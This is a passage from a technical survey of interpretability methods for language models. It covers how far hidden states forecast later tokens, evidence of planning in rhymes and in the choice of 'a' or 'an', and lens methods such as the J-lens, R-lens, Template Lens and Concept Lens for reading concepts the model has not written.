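Here $G$ is the model, $c$ is the prompt and $x$ is the original tokens. To learn the prompt, training adjusts only $c$, separately for each layer, so that the forecast distribution matches the original one. Prompts trained to forecast $N=1$ also worked well at the other distances.

The learned prompt was correct in 44%, 42% and 37% of cases on named entities at distances 1, 2 and 3. Pal and colleagues call this similar to or slightly below the results for all tokens, so the forecasts don't depend on names. Accuracy at $N=1$ rose from 26% where the model was least confident of its next token to 95% where it was most confident. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was probably more predictable than average.

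The paper also presents the Future Lens, a display of the forecasts for every layer and position. For "Marty McFly from", the early-layer states at "from" give places such as Australia. Starting around layer 6, the forecasts are about a movie, and at layer 25 the forecast is "Back to the Future" with high confidence.

### Why later tokens are clearest in the middle layers

The learned prompt predicted later tokens most accurately from the middle layers, with a peak at layer 14. Accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer.

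This is expected because training also rewards a hidden state for helping later positions. Those positions can't read the last layer's output, so that output is used only to predict the next token.

But the transplant method also determines the values at the two ends of the curve. If an experimenter copies the state after layer 28, the model's last step turns it into the original next-token prediction, so accuracy at $N=0$ has to be perfect. The same copy has no effect on later tokens, because no attention layer remains to carry it to the next position. A copy after layer 27 leaves one such layer. Part of the decline after the middle layers therefore reflects how few layers are left to read the state, even if the information is still there.

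The linear maps read the state directly and don't have this limitation, so their curves are a fairer guide to where the information is. At layer 28, the transplant's endpoint, a forecast of "York" can rely only on the prompt and the written token "New". The learned prompt's accuracy there is therefore a better baseline than the bigram model's for measuring what the state contributes, because GPT-J can do much more with "New" than a table of word pairs can.

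### Three explanations of a correct forecast

Suppose a readout correctly forecasts "h" and "appiness" from the state at "her". There are at least three possible reasons:

| Explanation | What the state at "her" contains | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model has selected the word | "Unhappiness" itself, which influences the later tokens | Change the representation and check whether the model writes another word |
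| Features that help now also help later | For example, that a noun for a negative feeling comes next | Train a model only to predict the next token and check whether the information remains |
| The decoder completes the phrase | Nothing beyond what predicts "un" | Repeat the forecast with a state from unrelated text |

The decoder is the easiest to check. Let $h$ be the real state and $h'$ a state from unrelated text, and give the decoder the same written tokens $x$ both times. The state's contribution to the forecast of a later token $w$ is

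$$\Delta = \log p(w \mid h, x) - \log p(w \mid h', x)$$

In an invented example, after "un" and "h", the decoder might give "appiness" a probability of 0.70 with the real state and 0.65 with the unrelated one. It predicts the token well either way, so $\Delta$ is only 0.07. After "un" alone, it might give "h" a probability of 0.30 with the real state and 0.02 with the unrelated one, so $\Delta$ is 2.7. The most informative token is "h", which distinguishes "unhappiness" from "unease" and "unrest", rather than the more predictable final token. Averaging accuracy over all later tokens hides this difference.

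A large $\Delta$ rules out the decoder as the only explanation, but it doesn't show that the model has selected "unhappiness", since a general expectation of a negative feeling would also make "h" more likely after "un".

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why a hidden state contains information about later tokens. One possibility is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that is irrelevant to the next token because it will be useful later. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to help at later positions.

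They separated the two with myopic training, which removes the part of the gradient that comes from errors at later positions. Later positions can still read the earlier states, but training no longer improves those states for their benefit. If $\ell_i$ is the loss at position $i$, the parameters $\tilde\theta$ are myopic when

$$\tilde{\theta} \in \underset{\theta}{\arg\min} \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde{\theta}, \dots, \tilde{\theta}, \theta)$$

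The last argument represents the parameters at the current position. The other arguments represent the parameters at earlier positions, which are held fixed during the minimization. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one. A large gap means preparing for later positions matters.

Wu and colleagues first checked that the method detects pre-caching where the task requires it. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random numbers $x_n$ with the target

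$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

where $z_n$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The best strategy is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, where it has no immediate use, and let later positions add up the results. At $p=0.3$, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, not far below the 1.26 that a model gets by always answering zero. Even at $p=0.01$, where about 90% of the sine values are never needed, the ordinary model learned to compute them.

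On English text, the gap was much smaller. These are the losses for models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, each trained on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, but reading the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Information from earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of this reduction, or 94%, so nearly all the benefit at this size comes from breadcrumbs. The third row estimates how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions. When a separate model supplies the earlier states, the new model can use all its computation to predict the next token, but its loss is only 0.02 lower.

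Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important with size in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This evidence is less direct because they applied myopic training to models that had already gone through ordinary training. A larger gap might partly mean that a large model takes longer to adapt to the new objective.

Neither result shows whether a model selects whole words. Choosing "unhappiness" may be the best way to predict "un", in which case a myopic model would also learn to do it. The choice would then be a breadcrumb, because it helps predict the current token, but the model would still have selected a whole word. Myopic training explains why the information is present, but researchers have to change that information to find out whether the model uses it to produce a particular word.

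### Changing the intended word

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This account follows Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026); Ameisen also worked on the earlier study. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers changed the planned word's representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

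Hanna and Ameisen define two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model is planning forward if removing a representation of Austin at "Texas" stops it from writing "Austin". It is planning backward only if the representation also causes it to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

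To find such representations, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the output of an MLP from the same input $h$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry, called a feature, should respond to a single concept. Researchers can then label a feature by the texts that activate it most, and strengthen it or set it to zero.

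### Choosing "a" or "an"

One of their tests comes close to measuring a single word in advance. The model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it needs information about a word it hasn't written yet.

Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models did progressively better, and the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. In a similar test with "is" and "are", smaller models could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so finding the answer wasn't the only obstacle.

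In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the coming word to zero, "an" became less likely in examples that a model had answered correctly. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in examples that the model had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Strengthening random features didn't help. The interventions had almost no effect in examples that required "a", probably because "a" is the default.

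The accountant features favour "an" largely through intermediate steps, rather than simply because their vectors point towards that token. The researchers tested this by repeating the intervention while holding all other features constant, and the effect was much weaker.

This is causal evidence that information about a word can affect the text before the word appears. How much of the word is present is less certain, because the article depends only on the word's first sound. The automatic search also accepted features that promote just the beginning of the word, such as "acc". A model that had predicted only "acc", and not the whole of "accountant", would still write "an". In a further test, strengthening the features in other text often made the model write the intended word but seldom the matching article, so promoting a word isn't enough on its own to adjust the text before it.

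Another explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one multi-token unit, so that choosing "an" is part of writing the unit. Hanna and Ameisen consider this possible, but note that "is 1" is unlikely to be a unit in "there is 1 dog left".

### Rhymes in Qwen

Rhyme requires a model to prepare over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets, and the 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Its features suggest that it prepares little for the rhyme during most of the second line. Near the end of that line, the model attends back to the end of the first line and retrieves the sound it has to match.

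The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added those for another. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme, but these didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. With the intervention still active, the model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either wording. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is no strong backward planning.

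They did find a few features for particular words that became active slightly earlier, such as one for "night" before "in the night". When they strengthened such features in models continuing children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word, but few outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and also adapted the context to it. These short phrases may be the better comparison for a word like "unhappiness", because the model has to prepare only a few tokens ahead.

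### Information that a probe finds but the model doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with activation patching on the same rhyming task, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyme from the state at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. Probes on ordinary text did no better than token frequency at that distance, but probes on couplets did much better. The advantage of the line break over the first token of the second line grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 at 1B parameters to 0.38 at 27B.

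Ma and Rui then took pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied states from one run into the other and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The table gives the results when they copied the states of all layers at one position:

| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
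| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Its states at the rhyme word had a strong effect in the early layers but lost it around layer 30, just as the states at the line break began to have an effect. The other models kept using the information at the rhyme word, even though a probe could find the rhyme at the line break.

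In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried, the rhyme switched in 57% of cases, compared with 63% when they replaced the entire state at the best single layer. Copying MLP outputs at the line break had no effect. These figures come from five pairs of prompts with twenty samples each, so they could change with other rhymes.

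The patches also don't show that the model has chosen a specific word by the line break, because a second line counts as switched if it ends in any word with the new rhyme. The line break could contain only the required sound, and the model could choose between "night" and "light" at the end of the second line. Counting how often the patched run ends in the same word as the source run would help distinguish a stored word from a stored sound.

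Model size matters in all these studies but isn't sufficient. In Qwen-3, the choice between "a" and "an" becomes reliable at 14 billion parameters. At the line break, Gemma-3 shows no effect at 12 billion and a large one at 27 billion, while Llama-3 shows none at 70 billion. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training explains the difference.

None of these tests measures the remaining subwords of a single word. The patching test suggested for "New York" and "New Delhi" would measure them if the two contexts led instead to "unhappiness" and "unease", and both words started with the token "un".

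### Averaging over the generated text

All the forecasts above start from one position. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked whether one position is enough to capture what a text is about. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia without the images, and prompted it to imagine what each scene would look like. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption. Wang and colleagues took the final-layer state at each of these tokens and compared single positions with the average over all of them:

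$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t=1}^{128} h_t$$

To score a representation, they checked whether it places captions close together when their images look alike. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of captions $i$ and $j$ according to the language model, and $L_{ij}$ the similarity of their images according to DINOv2, a separate vision model. The score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde{K}, \tilde{L} \rangle}{\sqrt{\langle \tilde{K}, \tilde{K}\rangle \langle \tilde{L}, \tilde{L}\rangle}}$$

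where the tilde marks a centring step that also corrects a bias in small samples. The score is 1 if both models arrange the examples in the same way and close to 0 if their arrangements are unrelated.

| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over all generated tokens | 0.411 |
| Largest value of each entry across generated tokens | 0.351 |
| Best single generated token | 0.291 |
| Average over prompt tokens | 0.184 |

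Averaging the prompt tokens did no better than using the best single token. Early prompt tokens can't attend to later ones, so they may add little except noise to the average.

A mixture of the first, middle and final thirds of the generated text also scored higher than any single third. The same held for mathematics problems, science questions and proteins, which used other references instead of images. Pairing captions with the wrong images removed the effect, so averaging doesn't raise the score automatically.

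Wang and colleagues conclude that meaning is distributed across the generated tokens. The results for whole descriptions support this, but perhaps simply because an average covers more of the words than any single state does. A final-layer state mostly predicts the next token, so if a description mentions a chimney at one point and the sea at another, each state may reflect only one of them, while the average combines both. Averaging the input embeddings of the same 128 tokens would show how much of the score comes from the mix of words alone.

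Some of their results suggest that the score depends on more than the mix of words. When they made the model begin its answer with "Let me recall what I know", the score of the individual states rose sharply before the text contained anything about the scene. The characteristic rises and falls along the text also disappeared when a different model processed the same words.

The study tested captions and problems, not single words, so it doesn't show that the meaning of "unhappiness" is spread over "un", "h" and "appiness". It does give a reason to be careful with negative results, because the positions together may identify a word even when a readout fails at each one separately. Morand and colleagues similarly decoded names more accurately from the average of all the token states than from the last one. An average over the states at "her", "un" and "h" could usefully be added to a forecast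 of "appiness", provided the baseline receives the same written tokens.

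## Reading a multi-token concept the model has not written

A model asked to name the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light should answer "event horizon". Before answering, it may identify the object as a black hole. The name "black hole" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the text contains no last subword of that name to decode.

For the concept "black hole", a readout that returns single tokens can at best show "black", which could also begin "black coffee" or "blackmail". Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" isn't enough, because "hole black" has the same average. Reading the complete concept requires a way to propose "black hole" as a candidate and a vector for the whole phrase to compare with the hidden state. Several methods from 2026 provide both by building on a single-token readout called the J-lens.

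### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) by asking how a small change in a hidden state would change what the model writes now or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. For each layer $l$ they compute the average

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{l}}\right]$$

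Each entry of $J_l$ gives the average change in one entry of a final-layer state per unit of change in one entry of the state at layer $l$. The average covers the same position and all later ones, in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own last step:

$$\text{JLens}(h^l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U^\top\, \text{LN}(J_l h^l)\big)$$

Here states are column vectors, so $W_U$ is transposed. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. $J_l$ also defines a vector for every token $w$ at every layer, $d_l(w) = J_l^\top \Gamma u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's unembedding vector and $\Gamma$ holds the fixed scaling factors of the final normalization. Tokens whose vectors have a larger dot product with $h^l$ rank higher.

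In a single text, the derivative reflects both what a direction generally leads the model to write and how the model uses that direction in that text. Averaging over many texts keeps mainly the general part. A word can therefore rank high even if the model never writes it, which distinguishes this readout from tests of forward planning.

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. At the fragment "ook" of "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "nine" high in some layers and "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

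The J-lens found intermediate concepts the model had not written more often than the logit lens did, although it predicted the next token less accurately through most of the network. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate concept. On multi-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

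Outside tests of the J-lens have given mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and calls the J-lens useful but limited. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Such a result would be expected if the task was next-token prediction, but would count against the method, at least for models of this size, if the task was detecting unspoken concepts.

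A concept's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue a passage with British spelling. The model correctly wrote "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions in the J-lens readout. When they asked the model to name the dialect, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage.

### The R-lens correction for early layers

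J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) suspected that errors build up as the calculation works back from the final layer. Their R-lens replaces some of the derivatives but leaves the model's normal computation unchanged.

The replacements come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing an output among its inputs. The shares should add up to the output, but multiplying each input by its ordinary derivative doesn't always achieve this. The following values illustrate the three changes:

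| Step | Output | Sum of shares, ordinary derivatives | Sum of shares, R-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two MLP branches, 3 × 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| The SiLU activation function at 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| Normalizing (3, 4), first entry | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

In the first row, each branch gets credit for the full product, so the R-lens halves both shares. SiLU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, and the R-lens treats that factor as fixed. It also treats the divisor in the normalization as fixed, because otherwise the shares would cancel, since doubling a state doesn't change its normalized version.

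For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it at that position. In Blank and colleagues' broader tests, the R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

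The R-lens no longer uses true derivatives, so its output isn't the average effect of a small change, and the claim that its directions matter needs separate evidence. Blank and colleagues tested this on 30 multi-step questions by deleting the direction of the intermediate concept. On nearly all models, deleting the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than deleting the J-lens or logit lens direction. They recommend the R-lens mainly for following a concept through the layers, since the J-lens usually finds the same concept in a later layer.

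A smaller sample may be enough to fit either lens. The files in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* come from 25 texts, and Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens fitted on ten texts did better than the logit and tuned lenses.

### Template Lens and Oracle Lens

Extending the J-lens to "black hole" requires more than taking another derivative. The probability of writing a phrase depends on first writing its opening tokens, so the calculation would also have to sample those tokens. Gurnee and colleagues offer two ways around this problem.

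Their Template Lens starts from a fixed list of about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to $w$ without using it. They averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages to get $\mu_w$, then subtracted the average $\mu$ over all words and adjusted for the spread of the states:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Under standard assumptions, the result is the direction that best separates contexts where $w$ comes next from other contexts.

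A result known as Stein's lemma connects this to the J-lens. For normally distributed states $x$ and a smooth function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$$

If $g$ is the probability of writing $w$ next, the left side is an average derivative like the one behind the J-lens, and the right side is proportional to the template. Real states aren't normally distributed, and $g$ depends on more than one state, so Gurnee and colleagues treat this argument only as motivation.

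In a transcript involving blackmail, the J-lens gave the fragments "black" and "ext", while the Template Lens gave "blackmail". The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German", but swapping the first-token vectors "tch" and "beeth" did not. Across 126 multi-step questions, J-lens readouts got sharply worse as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, and averaging the scores of its tokens didn't help. The Template Lens did about equally well at every length.

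The method has several faults. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the answer too soon, in early layers. A few irrelevant words keep appearing near the top of its ranking, and Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the list. At the final layer, the word the model was about to write was among the method's top ten only 67% of the time.

The Oracle Lens removes the need for a fixed list. Gurnee and colleagues train a model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into a template vector. They then freeze it and use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to read a hidden state and propose phrases. The oracle's reward is higher when a nonnegative weighted sum of the phrases' vectors is closer to the original state. On the blackmail transcript, the oracle produced "blackmail him by revealing". At most positions, though, its phrases read like continuations of the text. Phrases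 that commented on the situation appeared mainly at periods, line breaks and similar boundaries.

In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance of the states (after the same adjustment for spread). Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, reconstruct considerably more. They also pair a model that describes a state with one that rebuilds the state from the description, but the two are trained together. The describing model could therefore learn, for example, to mention the sea whenever a text is sarcastic, and the other model could learn to rebuild sarcasm from that mention, giving a good reconstruction from a false description. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the Oracle Lens invents less because its reconstructor can't adapt in this way.

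### Concept Lens on the event-horizon question

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, by Gong, Huang and Wang, presents Concept Lens, a method that uses neither the fixed list nor the extra models. It first finds candidates, then checks them against the hidden state. The main example is the event-horizon question, read at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

At that layer, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens takes tokens from several ranges of the ranking and tries each as the start of a concept. It gives the model the original question, tells it that a model reading the question will think of a concept, and supplies "black" as the concept's first token. The model can then continue with "hole". Concept Lens keeps the most probable completions as candidates.

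At this stage the model can see the question, so it may produce "black hole" by answering the question again. Gong, Huang and Wang found that models given the question and the correct first token completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases. A proposal is therefore not evidence about the hidden state, and the later score does not include the proposal's probability.

To get a vector for a candidate $C$, Concept Lens places it in a carrier prompt, which asks the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. Traces of the concept remain in the states while the model reads this unrelated fact. With $c$ as the carrier layer,

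$$v_C^{c} = \sum_t \alpha_t\big(h_t^{c}(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

The sum covers selected positions in the sentence about Paris. The average state at each position, $\mu_t$, is used to remove most of what the sentence contributes. The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, and Gong, Huang and Wang chose them using 300 single-token concepts so that the results agreed with the J-lens vectors. Because the model reads the phrase in order, "black hole" and "hole black" can produce different vectors.

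The carrier layer may not be the layer under examination, and different layers use different coordinates. Concept Lens therefore looks for a vector at the examined layer $s$ that would have the same effect on the final layer:

$$v_C^{s} = \underset{v}{\arg\min}\ \|J_s v - J_c v_C^{c}\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2$$

The second term prevents very large solutions. If $J_s$ scales a direction by a factor $\sigma$, the solution keeps a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ of the effect along that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, the share is 90% for $\sigma = 3$ but only 1% for $\sigma = 0.1$, so the solution almost entirely leaves out effects that layer $s$ can barely produce.

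The last step compares directions:

$$\text{score}(C) = m\left\langle \frac{\text{LN}(J_s v_C^{s})}{\|\text{LN}(J_s v_C^{s})\|},\ \text{LN}(J_s h^s)\right\rangle$$

Here $h^s$ is the hidden state and $m$ is the median length of the unembedding vectors. The same formula scores ordinary tokens, with each token's unembedding vector, scaled to length 1, replacing the fraction. "Black hole" therefore appears in a single ranking with "black" and every other token, and in this example it comes first.

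### Testing the vectors on split words

To check whether the carrier prompt produces the right vector, Gong, Huang and Wang used 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word in two, such as "air" and "port", derived a vector from the fragments, and looked for the closest of the 500 words' own J-lens vectors. The figures show how often it was the right one:

| Model | Concept Lens | First fragment only | Mean of fragments |
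|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.0% | 55.6% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 98.0% | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.2% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.4% | 58.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 48.2% | 52.4% |

The derived vectors identify the words very reliably, though they differ from the J-lens vectors. In a related check with the R-lens on three models, the right token ranked in the top ten of the whole vocabulary more than 99% of the time, but the median cosine was only 0.34 to 0.45.

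The baselines are weak because they combine fixed vectors and never let the model read the two fragments together. A model that joins subwords in its early layers should beat them easily. The last subword's own state would have been a stronger baseline. As in other tests with artificial splits, most of the words are common. The result supports using the carrier prompt to produce vectors, but it does not show whether those vectors can detect a concept that nobody has written down.

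### Finding unspoken concepts

Gong, Huang and Wang built 2,400 fill-in-the-blank questions in 1,200 pairs. Each question describes a concept of two to four tokens and asks for one of its properties, without naming the concept or the answer. The two questions in a pair ask for the same property of different concepts. GPT-5.5 wrote the questions from supplied concepts, and the researchers checked them.

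A question counted as a success if the expected concept ranked among the top ten entries at any layer in a band of middle layers. The first three columns show the success rate when the method had to find the concept itself, and the last three show the rate when the researchers added the expected concept to the candidates.

| Model | J-lens | R-lens | Template Lens | J-lens, supplied | R-lens, supplied | Template Lens, supplied |
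|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 91.9% | 95.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% | 80.2% | 90.6% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% | 83.3% | 81.8% | 80.8% |
| Average | 36.6% | 54.5% | 21.7% | 89.0% | 89.9% | 74.0% |

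Here, "J-lens" and "R-lens" mean the versions of Concept Lens built on each lens. The difference between them nearly disappears when the concept is supplied, so the R-lens helps mainly by suggesting better first tokens.

The Template Lens is at a disadvantage in the first comparison because its list contains only 25.7% of the expected concepts, even after Gong, Huang and Wang tripled it to 38,400 entries. When the concept was on the list, the method ranked it in the top ten about 77% to 91% of the time. The size of the list also partly explains the method's lower scores in the last column, because it ranks the supplied concept against all 38,400 entries, while Concept Lens ranks it against a much smaller set of proposals. Both methods also rank it against the vocabulary.

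Counting a success at any layer is a generous rule. For Llama-3.1-8B, the band runs from layer 4 to layer 29, which gives each concept 26 chances. Random rankings would still succeed less than 1% of the time, so luck doesn't explain the results. But results at a single layer are less clear than in the black-hole example. In a control at one fixed layer, limited to questions where the model had proposed the right concept, that concept ranked first among the proposals in only 5% to 13% of cases.

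### Whether the score depends on the hidden state

A model can often guess the missing concept from the question alone. Gong, Huang and Wang tested this with candidates that the models had proposed without any first-token clue. They ranked the candidates by the Concept Lens score and by the probability the model gave each phrase as a continuation, which requires no comparison with a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Concept Lens score put the expected concept in the top ten 98.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for probability. In Gemma-3-12B the figures were 86.6% and 72.6%, but in the other three models the Concept Lens score led by only two to four percentage points.

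Those small leads may not mean much, because the Concept Lens score could use its best layer for each question, while the probability was a single number. Retrieving the right concept is therefore not enough to show that the method has read it from the state. This problem resembles the bias towards familiar answers in Patchscopes.

Exchanging the hidden states between paired questions is a better test. The researchers kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and scored them against the states from both questions. In 85.5% to 98.5% of pairs, each state gave its own question's concept a higher score than the other concept. When they exchanged the states, the scores did not favour the correct concept for both questions in any pair, so the score does depend on the state. However, the two concepts usually belong to different subjects, so a state that reflected only the topic of gravity and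 light might still score "black hole" above an unrelated concept.

A harder test used the 37 pairs whose concepts share a first token:

| Model | Concept Lens | Mean of token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 37 | 18 of 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26 of 37 | 7 of 37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 of 37 | 7 of 37 |

A pair counted only if both states favoured the right concept. By this measure, the method succeeded on 26 pairs in Qwen3.6-27B and 25 in Llama-3.3-70B. These results are the most direct evidence of whether the method can tell "black hole" from "black coffee", and they are much lower than those of the split-word test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full method did only slightly better than averaging the token vectors.

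Candidates from the same topic, such as "neutron star" and "dark matter" for the event-horizon question, would make the test even stricter. Pairs of questions that share most of their words but require different concepts would also help.

### Swapping one concept for another

Concept swaps test whether the vectors affect the answer. For a question that requires concept $C$, Gong, Huang and Wang removed the direction of $C$ from the states and added the direction of its partner $D$. If the model uses these directions, it should move towards the answer to the partner question. At each edited layer,

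$$\tilde{h} = h - \langle h, \hat v_C\rangle\, \hat v_C + \beta\, \hat v_D, \qquad \beta = |\langle h_D, \hat v_D\rangle|$$

where $\hat v_C$ and $\hat v_D$ have length 1 and $h_D$ is the final state of the partner question. The strength $\beta$ comes from the unedited partner run, so the researchers couldn't adjust it until the swap worked. They removed $C$ at the last 12 positions of the question and added $D$ at as many final positions as it has tokens.

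A clean swap means that the partner's answer entered the ten most likely outputs and the original answer left them. These are the rates for Concept Lens with the J-lens and for the controls:

| Model | Full swap | Add $D$ only | Remove $C$ only | Add a random direction | Template Lens swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 22.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.2% | 31.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
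| Qwen3-14B | 41.9% | 24.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.7% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.0% | 54.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 9.8% |

With the R-lens, full swaps succeeded in 18.9% to 59.4% of trials. The random direction had the same strength as the real one, so the effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size.

Adding $D$ shows that a concept's vector can steer the model towards a related answer, but this could happen even if the model had never represented $C$. In Llama-3.3-70B, adding $D$ alone did nearly as well as the full swap. Removing $C$ is more informative about the original computation. With $C$ removed, the original answer stayed in the top ten in 30% to 43% of trials, compared with 90% to 97% when the researchers added a random direction.

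The removal test had no matching control, such as deleting an equally large component from an unrelated concept. The vector for "black hole" may also overlap with the vector for "event horizon". If so, removing the concept would also remove part of the answer. Deleting only the part of the concept vector perpendicular to the answer's vector would separate the effect of removing the concept from the effect of removing the answer.

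The poor Template Lens results are harder to interpret because Gurnee and colleagues found that template swaps worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, though the protocols and models differ. The adjustment for spread also shrinks the directions in which states vary most, so $\beta$ may be small for templates, which would weaken the edit.

### What the methods cost

Gong, Huang and Wang compared the compute needed to prepare each method for Qwen3.6-27B. They left out the compute needed to fit the J-lens, which Concept Lens and the Template Lens both need. An A100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia A100 processor.

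| | Concept Lens | Template Lens | Oracle Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers covered | 52 | 52 | 1 |
| Preparation, A100-hours | 0.05–0.1 | 20–30 | 2,000–4,000 (estimate) |
| Payments for outside models | $0 | $1,500–2,000 | $0 |
| Storage | 5 GiB | 43 GiB | 169 GiB |
| Typical time per reading | 4.4 s | 0.56 s | 5.1 s |

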